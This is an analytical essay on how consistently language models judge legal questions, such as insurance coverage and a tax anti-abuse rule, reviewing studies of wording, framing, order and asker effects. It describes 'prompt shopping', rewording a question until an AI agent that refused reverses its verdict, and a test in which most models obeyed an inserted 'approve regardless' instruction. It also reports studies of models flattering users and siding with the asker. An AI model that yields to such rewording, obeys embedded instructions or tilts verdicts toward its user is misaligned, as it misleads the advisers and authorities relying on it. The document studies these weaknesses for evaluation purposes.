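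In one scenario, the contractor John has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping". He installs an in-ground trampoline for a family, who successfully sue him after their daughter is injured on it. Each form of the question began with an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping". The table gives shortened versions of the questions that followed. Its last column shows how often, across all 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario, the verdict under each form differed from the model's majority verdict across the nine forms.

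| Form | Question | Answer that means "covered" | In the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| No/yes | Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Negation | Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Agreement | Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Options, flipped | A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 24% |
| Options | A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 39% |
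| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |

Models gave the same verdict in all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, and five of those were GPT-4's. Of all verdicts, 32% differed from the same model's majority verdict on that scenario. Random coin tosses would give about 36%, so as a group these models were barely more consistent than chance.

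Much of this instability probably comes from models favoring a particular answer regardless of the insurance claim. A model that answered "yes" or "A" to everything would return "covered" in five of the nine forms and "not covered" in the other four. The instruction-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, which suggests that it was doing something close to this. It called every claim covered on the plain yes/no form, so testing only that form would have made it look perfectly consistent. Five other models gave the same verdict on at least 127 scenarios in the yes/no form, and Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks.

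GPT-4 was much more consistent. On 120 of the scenarios, it gave the same verdict in seven or eight of the nine forms. Still, two people who each picked a form at random would have gotten opposite verdicts from GPT-4 about 31% of the time.

That figure may be unfair to the model, because some of the forms would confuse people too. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge this for "disagree that John is not covered". The survey respondents saw only one form of the question, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Without the four forms that caused the most trouble, GPT-4 gave a unanimous verdict on 92 of the 138 scenarios, and two people using different forms would have received opposite verdicts 14% of the time. The 14% figure is somewhat generous, since the researchers chose which forms to drop after seeing the results.

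The study also tested whether the models agreed with people. For each question, the researchers took the probability that the model's first token meant "covered" and subtracted the probability that it meant "not covered":

Δ = *p*(covered) − *p*(not covered).

If a model matched public opinion exactly, Δ would be 1 when every respondent said "covered", −1 when every respondent said "not covered" and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers fitted a straight line to the data and calculated *R*², the share of the variation in human opinion that Δ accounts for. GPT-4 did best, with an *R*² of 0.60 on the yes/no form. The larger instruction-tuned Llama reached 0.52 on the same form, and no other model exceeded 0.27 on any form.

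A classifier based on GPT-4's Δ, with a cut-off that the researchers set using the human answers, matched the human majority in 83% of the scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have matched it in 61%, so GPT-4's skill was about 0.56 by the formula used earlier for advisers' predictions. GPT-4 was badly wrong about Belinda, a sculptor whose policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She had filled her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered" (Δ was 0.85), but only 17% of people agreed.

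Rewording the question could undo even a good match with human opinion. The large Llama's share of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points when the question asked whether it agreed that a claim was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that the claim was covered. Under one wording, the model leaned more towards "covered" on claims that fewer people thought were covered.

### Two thousand paraphrases

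Advisers who consult an AI agent are more likely to paraphrase a question than to ask whether the agent disagrees that an arrangement is not abusive. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi (not the Choi who studied Korean tax penalties) tested the effect of paraphrasing in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation*, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured how much the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. He concluded that the models were highly sensitive to phrasing. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the text substantially. A few of the changed answers may therefore have been correct responses to a slightly different question.

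Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi measured the wrong thing. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 65%, the wording has had a large effect but the more likely answer is still "yes". They used Choi's figures to estimate how often the verdict itself changed for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

| Scenarios | Share of paraphrases that changed GPT-4.1's verdict |
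|---|---|
| The steadiest | At most 1.8% |
| The second | At most 3.0% |
| The third | 2% to 9% |
| The two least steady | 28% to 52%, and 31% to 47% |

These figures support both sides. The defenders are right that rewording hardly changed the verdict in two of the disputes. But in two others the outcome depended largely on the phrasing, and an average over all five would hide this. Arbel and Hoffman explain the bad cases by noting that all five disputes are among the most contested that reach appeal courts. But people mainly need help predicting contested cases, since advisers can already tell whether something like giving up salary for a pension is abusive.

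They also criticise how Choi extracted his verdicts. He used two methods, one based on the probability of the first token and one that had the model report its confidence. His results for one scenario imply that at least 28% of the paraphrases changed the verdict under the first method, but at most 3.5% did under the second. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which a model's most likely first token often differed from the answer it went on to write. The same objection could apply to Purushothama and colleagues, who also used first tokens. But they ended their prompts with a cue for a final answer, and when they read about 1,240 of the large Llama's responses by hand, the first token had given the wrong verdict in only 10. A more serious limitation of both studies is that they forced an immediate answer, which prevents the model from working through the question first.

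Arbel and Hoffman's other main argument is that people are no better than the models. In one part of Choi's study, people and models answered questions about ordinary meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, compared with 19.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

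This comparison shows that a model's answer is about as close to the average as a random person's, but not how people respond to rewording. Someone who firmly believes that a taco is a sandwich may be far from the average and still give the same answer to every wording of the question. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to answer several versions of each question, with enough time between them to forget their earlier answers.

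The defenders have some evidence that models track what people think. Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on questions about ordinary meaning from decided American cases, and it agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them. He concluded that models can follow public consensus at least as reliably as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues see similar numbers as a reason for caution, because a judge who relied on such a model would be misled in about one of every five or six cases. The two positions are compatible, since a model can be as accurate as a court and still not deserve much trust.

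Arbel and Hoffman tried to close the epistemic gap by testing models on questions with known answers. They hid a clause in a real contract and asked models, practising lawyers and laypeople to choose what it said from four options. Recent models chose correctly 88% of the time, against 59% for the lawyers and about half for the laypeople. This is good evidence that models can extract a lot of information from a contract. The method is harder to apply to anti-abuse rules, because there is no hidden text against which to check whether an arrangement was abusive.

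The same experiment shows why consistent verdicts can be a bad sign. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote their contracts to favour the opposite party, the accuracy of the models, which they call "excessively obstinate", fell to 60%. The models tended to predict the usual term even when the rest of the contract pointed the other way. Similarly, a model that strongly associates employee benefit trusts with tax avoidance could call an arrangement abusive however the question is worded, even after the facts are changed so that it no longer is.

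### Newer models

The clearest test of a newer model follows up the insurance study. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human answers on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning, using fewer forms of the question. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording but still did not follow human opinion closely. The robustness would be expected if much of the older instability came from misreading negatives, because a model that can work through "disagree that he is not covered" step by step should rarely misunderstand what "yes" means. Reasoning is less likely to help where the arguments on each side are almost equally strong.

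Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of 145 newly filed contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle and asked recent models whether party A should win. In a separate session, they asked whether party B should win. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Reversing the question is more realistic than most of the nine forms, since a tax authority and a taxpayer would naturally ask about the same arrangement from opposite sides.

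The remaining 15% is not all due to wording. The models might sometimes have contradicted themselves if they had received the identical question twice, as GPT-5.1 did on split appeal decisions. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to run each version several times and calculate

effect of rewording = *D*<sub>between</sub> − *D*<sub>within</sub>,

where *D*<sub>between</sub> is how often two runs with different wordings disagree, and *D*<sub>within</sub> is how often two runs with the same wording do. If *D*<sub>within</sub> for the contract questions were 10%, wording would account for only 5 percentage points of the disagreement.

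Larger models can also be less steady than smaller ones. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested how models handle legal sources and found that they were sensitive to superficial formatting and too confident when someone had altered the context. Larger models were more prone to this, perhaps because they are better at following whatever instructions a text seems to contain. An adviser who pastes in a neatly formatted memorandum might therefore get a different verdict from one who types the same points as a paragraph.

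Current reasoning models probably handle simple rewording far better than the models in the insurance study. There is little evidence on contested questions, but GPT-4.1's results suggest that wording could still determine the answer to some of them.

### Rewording a question about abuse

Ordinary meaning is whatever most speakers would say, so a survey can check it. The test in section 207 is legal, so a model that faithfully reproduced public opinion about tax avoidance could apply it wrongly. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models followed lay intuitions about negligence, consent and contracts more closely than legal doctrine, though they often exaggerated or understated the size of an effect. That helps someone who wants to know what a jury might think, but someone who asks whether a scheme is "abusive" without supplying the statute may get an answer about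 whether it seems unfair.

Section 207 also depends on what people could reasonably think, and a model may be a poor guide to the range of reasonable opinion. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 legal questions about reasonableness. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but varied less, and they seemed to favour governments and corporations. On 19 questions, a statistical test showed that the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's, though the difference was extreme on only four. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. If models agree with each other more than people do, a researcher who treats their agreement as proof that no reasonable person could disagree will find too many arrangements abusive.

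A fair test of section 207 therefore needs questions that are equivalent in law. Many natural ways of asking about abuse are not.

| Question about an arrangement | Same as "Is it abusive under section 207?" |
|---|---|
| Does it meet the section 207 definition of abusive? | Yes |
| Is it outside the section 207 definition of abusive? | Yes, with the answers reversed |
| Could anyone reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action in relation to the tax provisions? | Yes, with the answers reversed |
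| Is it a reasonable course of action? | No, it omits half of the double reasonableness test |
| Is it artificial? | No, contrived steps are only one factor |
| Would HMRC win in court? | No, HMRC could win under the ordinary tax rules |

If a model answers the last three differently from the first three, it may be applying the law correctly. Treating all six as paraphrases would then count a correct distinction as inconsistency. Before testing any model, a researcher could ask a couple of tax lawyers to confirm that each rewording is equivalent.

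Negation needs particular care because the statutory test already contains a "cannot". A "yes" to the statutory wording therefore counts against the taxpayer, while a "yes" to the third question in the table counts in the taxpayer's favour. The open models in the insurance study would probably have struggled with this. A current reasoning model should manage, but a researcher can check by having it explain its verdict in a sentence and seeing whether the explanation matches the "yes" or "no".

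A small experiment could test ten equivalent wordings of the question on the ten arrangements described earlier. Running each combination 20 times would take 2,000 calls, enough to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs and to show whether changes in judgment are concentrated in borderline cases like the circular loan. The model should be free to reason before it answers, as it would be when an adviser uses it.

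### Searching for a favourable wording

This instability hurts an honest adviser who chooses an unlucky wording, and someone who wants a particular verdict can exploit it by rewording the question until they get that verdict. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". If an AI agent refuses to help with an arrangement, and each rewording has an independent 10% chance of changing its verdict, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten rewordings will succeed.

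Rewording is harder to prevent than resubmission, because a provider that removes all randomness from a model stops only the variation between identical prompts.

The next table includes some of the rates that Arbel and Hoffman calculated from Choi's paraphrases.

| Chance that one rewording changes the verdict | Chance of success within ten | Rewordings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 17% | 165 |
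| 3% | 26% | 99 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 28% | 96% | 10 |

So a rate that Arbel and Hoffman reasonably consider low may still be too high for an agent that has to withstand people deliberately searching for a wording that changes its answer. Writing 165 paraphrases by hand would be tedious, but a model can write them. Choi had one write 2,000 for each dispute.

The assumption of independence is reasonable if someone draws paraphrases at random for a single arrangement whose rate is known. It fails if 10% is an average over many arrangements. Suppose half of them have a rate of 2% and the other half a rate of 18%. The average is still 10%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds only 52% of the time. If the verdict changes under every rewording for a tenth of the arrangements and never for the rest, that figure falls to 10%. A planner might search for a long time without success if the scheme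 is flagrant, but need only two or three attempts if it is borderline.

A planner, however, can search deliberately rather than at random, by reading the reasons for a refusal and removing whatever phrase seems to have caused it. Waldon and colleagues did something similar with the questions from *Snell* and *Deleon*. They made small edits designed to reverse the conclusion and succeeded in both cases. This shows that people can find such weaknesses on purpose, though two hand-picked examples can't show how common they are.

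Searching for a wording that produces the desired verdict also makes reported verdicts less informative. Suppose a model clears an ordinary plan in 90% of wordings and a contrived one in 10%. If an adviser asks once, the model is nine times as likely to clear the ordinary plan as the contrived one. If the adviser instead tries up to ten wordings and shows the client only a favourable answer, the adviser will almost always find one for the ordinary plan and will find one for the contrived plan 65% of the time. A favourable answer is then only about one and a half times as likely for the ordinary plan, so it gives the client very little information. An official who wanted to penalise a taxpayer could search for an unfavourable verdict in the same way.

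Newsom argued that judges can make their use of models transparent by publishing their queries and the full answers, but this helps only if they include the unsuccessful queries. Lawyers already expect disputes about how queries are phrased. In *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation*, Tamara Bruno of the law firm Pillsbury suggests that the parties may start to need experts on prompts.

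One response is to set the wording in advance. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", giving each simulated person a realistic demographic background. The simulated answers did not differ statistically significantly from the real ones. He proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a locked prompt, so that neither side in a dispute can adjust the question. Someone must still choose the wording, and the insurance study suggests that this choice can affect both the accuracy and the stability of the answers.

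Fixing the wording of the question would also leave the planner free to choose how to describe the arrangement. The directors in the gold scheme could write that they "received gold and later realised its value", or that they "sold the gold immediately for cash". The first description is misleading because it omits the speed of the sale, which the panel thought important, so a model could properly treat it differently. But a planner could also keep every relevant fact and write "disposed of the gold the same day" instead of "immediately sold the gold". An agent that always asked its question in the same words could still give different verdicts on those two descriptions.

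## Changing facts and framing that should not matter

Someone who describes an arrangement to a model chooses more than the wording. The description might mention that a director has a sick child, put the company's arguments last, or reveal that the person asking works for the company. Section 207 makes none of this relevant, so none of it should change the verdict. To test for a framing effect, a researcher holds the legally relevant facts fixed, changes one irrelevant thing and compares how often the model returns "abusive":

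framing effect = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of "abusive" verdicts under the two versions.

Facts that are sad but irrelevant are surprisingly hard to find. Suppose the directors in the gold scheme needed money at once for a child's operation. This arouses sympathy, but it might also help to explain why they sold the gold immediately, which the panel considered abnormal. If the child instead fell ill a year later, the illness would be just as sad but would not help to explain the scheme.

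### Sympathy and precedent

The best-known experiment of this kind was first run on US federal judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave them an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

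*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal as 31 judges. According to a review of the study by a federal judge and Nancy Rapoport, the model and the judges received the same facts, briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled the model.

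In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by the stated legal rule and sets aside fairness, sympathy or purpose. They tried to make it decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

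The study is better evidence about the model than about judges, because only 31 judges took part and about 15 saw each kind of defendant. A difference of less than roughly 35 percentage points between the two groups could easily be chance. The study also used only one case.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compares a rule with a standard. The subject plays a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota who must decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska governs a claim about a car accident. In some versions the judge's own state uses a rule, which usually picks the state where the accident happened. In others it uses a standard, which picks the state most closely connected with the dispute. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the versions also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 reached the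 legally correct result every time, and 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard, though some other models did. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 52% figure looks very poor, since a judge who tossed a coin between Kansas and Nebraska would be right half the time. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives. That explanation is much weaker for the judges who had to apply a rule.

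The result is encouraging for anyone who wants models to apply standards consistently, but the researchers could work out the correct state in advance, even under the standard. Nobody can do that for an arrangement like the circular loan to use old losses, where HMRC itself sets out a case for each side.

### Noise in models and people

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a much larger comparison, collecting about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decided short cases where a legal rule conflicted with the justice of the situation. The models' decisions were far less noisy than the people's.

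Some of that gap arises because many runs of one model resemble one person answering repeatedly, while a sample of judges contains many people. The temperature setting might also make models look more uniform than they are. To reduce this effect, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, chose for each model the temperature at which its answers varied most like people's. Models and people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. The standard deviation of the answers to a given question still averaged 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, compared with 1.16 for people.

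People's decisions also vary for reasons unrelated to the case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research finding that more attractive defendants received less severe outcomes, and that approving one asylum case made approval of the next less likely. A model that starts each case in a new conversation cannot make the asylum error because it doesn't see the previous case.

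Emotional stories also have little effect on models' decisions when the rules give a clear answer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested this with decisions about loans, university grades and emergency care. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. One version added a vivid account of danger and insecure housing. Another added a passage of about the same length on a neutral subject, such as a botanical garden, to control for prompt length. A third raised the score to 700, which should change the decision.

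Across eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way. Large shifts in opposite directions probably aren't cancelling out in this average, because only 2.9% of matched pairs of answers differed. Those changes went almost equally in both directions.

This finding may not extend to anti-abuse tests. When Chun and Elkins changed a relevant fact, the models usually changed their decisions as they should, but they did so only 44% and 55% of the time in two scenarios about whether a student had adequate documents, which required something closer to judgment. When the researchers added immigration cases, they also excluded rules with many waivers or rebuttable presumptions, because an emotional story could properly affect the legal analysis there. A test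 of what is reasonable is more like those excluded rules than like a credit score.

When Chun and Elkins used a cruder method, inserting an instruction to approve regardless, seven of the same eight models complied.

### The order of the evidence

The order in which the two sides of a tax dispute present their cases should not change the verdict. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, shown in varying order. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the set-ups, they also gave a rating after the first block. Each model made 720 final ratings. The human ratings used for comparison come from an earlier study of 120 people in Poland,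 including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

| Who rated, and how | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with an earlier rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with an earlier rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
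| GPT-5.2, with an earlier rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Putting the incriminating evidence last raised people's ratings by about 1.3 points, GPT-4o's by about 1.5 and GPT-5.2's by about 0.4, averaged over the two procedures. The mix of cases varied slightly between the cells of the table, so the smallest differences are approximate.

Reversing the order shifts GPT-5.2's ratings about a third as much as people's, but whether its verdicts are also more stable depends on the case. The published statistics imply that ratings of the same case under the same conditions had a standard deviation of about 0.65 points for GPT-5.2, 1 point for GPT-4o and 2.6 points for people. If ratings follow a bell curve, and any rating above some threshold counts as a guilty verdict, the effect can be estimated for a case whose average rating across both orders is exactly at the threshold. Reversing the order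 would then move the share of guilty verdicts from about 38% to 62% for GPT-5.2, from 40% to 60% for people, and from 22% to 78% for GPT-4o.

In the closest cases, then, the order would affect GPT-5.2's verdicts as much as people's, because its judgments have so little noise that even a small shift can change the verdict. In a clearer case, 1.5 points above the threshold, reversing the order changes the share of guilty verdicts by about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 17 for people.

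The earlier rating matters for section 207 because a researcher might naturally ask about the test in stages, starting with whether the steps are contrived. GPT-4o's final ratings were higher when it had already given a rating, whichever evidence came last. For GPT-5.2, this increase appeared mainly when the incriminating evidence came last. A researcher who first asks a model for a provisional view of an arrangement may therefore get a different final verdict from one who asks only once.

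Telling the models to act as impartial legal experts did not reliably change the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it by 0.32 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The models had to reply with only a number, so these results may not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in their split appeal decisions. This changed the result in 16.4% of trials for one DeepSeek model, which did not consistently favour whichever side came first. They conclude that order has a significant effect beyond ordinary instability, but the effect may be fairly small for this model. Its repeat stability without arguments was 92%, so two identical runs would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how the instability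 is spread across cases. If its stability with arguments was similar, reversing the order added between 2 and 8 percentage points to the rate of disagreement.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that the models' early impressions tended to persist, so later evidence doesn't always count for more. An adviser therefore can't rely on putting the best argument last, and a researcher has to measure whether earlier or later evidence counts for more for each model and task.

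### Who is asking, and who is answering

The experiments above presented each dispute from an outsider's point of view. But an adviser who asks an AI agent about a client's plan has a stake in the answer, and the prompt will often reveal that stake.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how labelling one side as the user's own affects a model's judgment of everyday disputes, such as one about cleaning up after cooking. The prompt gave both positions and labelled one "my side" and the other "their side". Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.3 logits (units of log-odds), about enough to take a verdict from 1% likely to 99% likely. The shift was even larger for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

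Models also judge people more gently when speaking to them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent moral judgments of people's posts with the judgments in their replies to the writers. Claude's judgments changed least, but in 27.7% of the posts where it had independently judged the writer to be in the wrong, its reply took the opposite view. It never found a writer to be in the wrong in its reply after independently judging that they weren't.

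*DLawBench* (2026) suggests that legal reasoning can hide flattery, although a legal test might leave less room for it than these moral verdicts about ordinary life. The benchmark has models advise simulated clients and checks the advice against court records. The models tended to accept the client's account and then use their legal knowledge to support it, so someone reading only the advice would see competent legal analysis. If a director told such a model that buying gold was a normal way to reward staff, it might write a well-argued memorandum that starts from that assumption.

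If an adviser asks for the best argument that an arrangement is acceptable, or HMRC asks for the best argument against it, the model should supply that argument. Taking the asker's side becomes a problem when the question asks for a verdict. No published experiment appears to have measured how far the asker's stated interest shifts a verdict under a general anti-avoidance rule. Until one does, the near-perfect records from neutral case files probably overstate how well a model will answer a taxpayer's own adviser.

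The role a prompt assigns to the model can also matter. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* gave its simulated jurors different profiles and found that ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. A model playing a judge and one playing a campaigner against tax avoidance could well disagree about the same arrangement.

### Formalism and the purpose of a rule

A judge can be a formalist by ignoring sympathy for the parties, or by ignoring what a rule is for. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) uses the second sense, defining formalism as avoiding purposive reasoning and relying on few arguments. Section 207 requires a judge to ignore sympathy and pay close attention to purpose. Posner and Saran varied sympathy but not purpose, so a model could pass both of their tests and still be unsuited to applying section 207.

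Nunes and colleagues varied whether conduct violated a rule's purpose. In one case, a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet complies with the text but defeats the purpose. An abusive arrangement is like the barefoot guest, since it satisfies the words of a relief but defeats its purpose.

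Both the text and the purpose of a rule affected the judgments of every model tested. This was true of the older models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, even on cases written after their training data ended. That is good evidence that models can do more than match facts to words. The text usually had more effect than the purpose, and roughly twice as much in a newer group that included GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When older models had to answer yes or no about people who had defeated only the purpose, Claude 3 Opus judged that they had broken the rule in about a fifth of its answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about half. The text also had more effect than the purpose on human judgments.

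This does not show that the models would get section 207 wrong. It is reasonable to say that the barefoot guest broke no rule, just as the directors in the gold scheme may have met every condition of the relief. An anti-abuse test involves a further question, which Nunes and colleagues did not put to the models. But the results suggest that a model may rely on a rule's literal wording if it is prompted only to say whether an arrangement "complies with the law".

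An irrelevant sentence changed how strictly some models applied a rule's text. The researchers reminded the models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds, although each model wrote a single token in both conditions. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified violations of only a rule's text as breaking the rule 54% of the time with the four-second reminder and 70% of the time with the 15-second reminder. The reminders had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2, but they affected all four models in the newer group.

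Katz and Zamir found that instructions had a much stronger effect. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and those told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, although similar prompts had failed to do so with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*.

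A statutory anti-abuse test lies between applying the conditions of a relief and deciding by justice, because it is a legal rule that requires the judge to look behind other legal rules. A model that takes "follow the law" to mean the conditions of the relief will clear the gold scheme. If it decides by justice instead, it may condemn whatever seems unfair, although the Supreme Court of Canada has rejected moral disapproval as a ground for finding abuse.

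A defender of formalism can reply that section 207 is also law. It requires the judge to consider the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, so a model that applies it literally has to reason about purpose. This reply seems right if the prompt includes section 207 and asks the model to apply it. It is less reassuring for an AI agent told only to help with lawful plans, because that instruction doesn't specify which law to follow when two conflict.

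The newest models may also be less rigid than those Katz and Zamir tested. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, and lawyers wrote three judgments for each: the court's actual judgment, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that argued from unsupported legal grounds. On 128 of these cases, the researchers recorded which judgment each model's outcome most resembled. GPT-5.6's outcome most resembled the court's judgment in 94% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's did in 84%. The four commercial models tested missed the court's judgment 53 times in total, and 39 of those outcomes were closest to the judgment that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances.

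So recent models can weigh circumstances, and when they fail they tend to follow the letter of the statute. The prompts also supplied comparable precedents, which are scarce for a new tax scheme.

Consistent mistakes have different consequences from random ones. If each of 100 officials has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a scheme, about 20 of 100 users will be wrongly cleared, and none can count on it beforehand. If all the officials rely on one model that always clears the scheme, all 100 users will be cleared, and promoters can sell it with confidence. But the tax authority needs to find a consistent mistake only once. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that the models' consistency might also be a weakness. Since law students are similarly rigid, he asked, "Would you want law students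 to be judges?" That worry is fair for criminal appeals, but there is a stronger case for a rigid judge who reads the right statute in tax, where the complaint against anti-abuse rules is that nobody can predict them.

### An illustration with the gold scheme

The prompts below illustrate how a researcher could test for these effects. They are not results. Each pair starts from the text of section 207, the same facts about the gold scheme and a request to decide whether the arrangement is abusive. The last column shows what the law requires.

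| What changes | One version | Other version | The verdict should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A year later, Mr X spends his share on his child's operation | A year later, he spends it on a sports car | Stay the same |
| Order | HMRC's arguments come last | The company's arguments come last | Stay the same |
| Asker | "I advise the company" | "I work for HMRC" | Stay the same |
| Role | "You are a judge" | "You are a helpful assistant" | Stay the same |
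| Instruction | "Follow the law" | "Do justice" | Stay the same |
| A relevant fact | The directors receive gold and sell it at once | The directors receive taxed salary | Change |

A model instructed to "Follow the law" might check the conditions of the relief, find that the directors met them and answer "not abusive". If instructed to "Do justice", it might answer "abusive" on the ground that two company owners received £300,000 untaxed. The second answer agrees with the panel's, but the reason given does not count under section 207. A researcher who tested only the gold scheme could easily conclude that "Do justice" is the better instruction.

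Adding HMRC's example of interest partly assigned to a tax haven would expose the mistake. That arrangement also includes a contrived step, but HMRC accepts it because the result fits the purpose of the rules.

| How the model decides | Gold scheme | Interest partly assigned to a tax haven |
|---|---|---|
| By the conditions of the relief | Not abusive | Not abusive |
| By whether the result seems fair | Abusive | Probably abusive |
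| By the purpose of the tax rules | Abusive | Not abusive |

Only a model that reasons about purpose would judge both arrangements correctly. The other two could give the same pair of verdicts every time, regardless of the sick child or the sports car, and each would always be wrong about one of the arrangements.

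## Asking a different model

A tax adviser can plan around a model that always clears the gold scheme only if that model will judge it, and often the adviser can't know which model will. A client's bank might screen arrangements with one company's model and HMRC with another's, and a single piece of legal software may use several. In Legal Tech Monitor's *Why AI Will Create More Legal Work, Not Less* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Filevine says that its product already sends a query through multiple models. A model's version may also change between the day the client signs and the day somebody examines the arrangement.

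No published experiment appears to have compared models' verdicts under a general anti-avoidance rule, but a large study of contract advice shows how much models can disagree on a related question.

### Advice on breaking a contract

Suppose a carpenter agrees to fit out a shop, and then another customer offers much more for the same week. If the carpenter can cover the shopkeeper's losses and still earn more, economists call breaking the contract an "efficient breach". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this is acceptable. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay if you break it. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that payment alone does not put right a deliberate breach.

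Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, asked five leading systems whether a party should break a contract, and collected 158,388 recommendations. The basic prompt gave the model no professional role. It described a more profitable opportunity and said that damages would fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. If a legal service sent each question at random to either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, two clients with identical facts would get opposite advice about half the time, even though each model nearly always gives the same answer.

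In a shorter article with the same title, Rizner reports that all the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. He suggests that they may have differed because of the norms built into each one.

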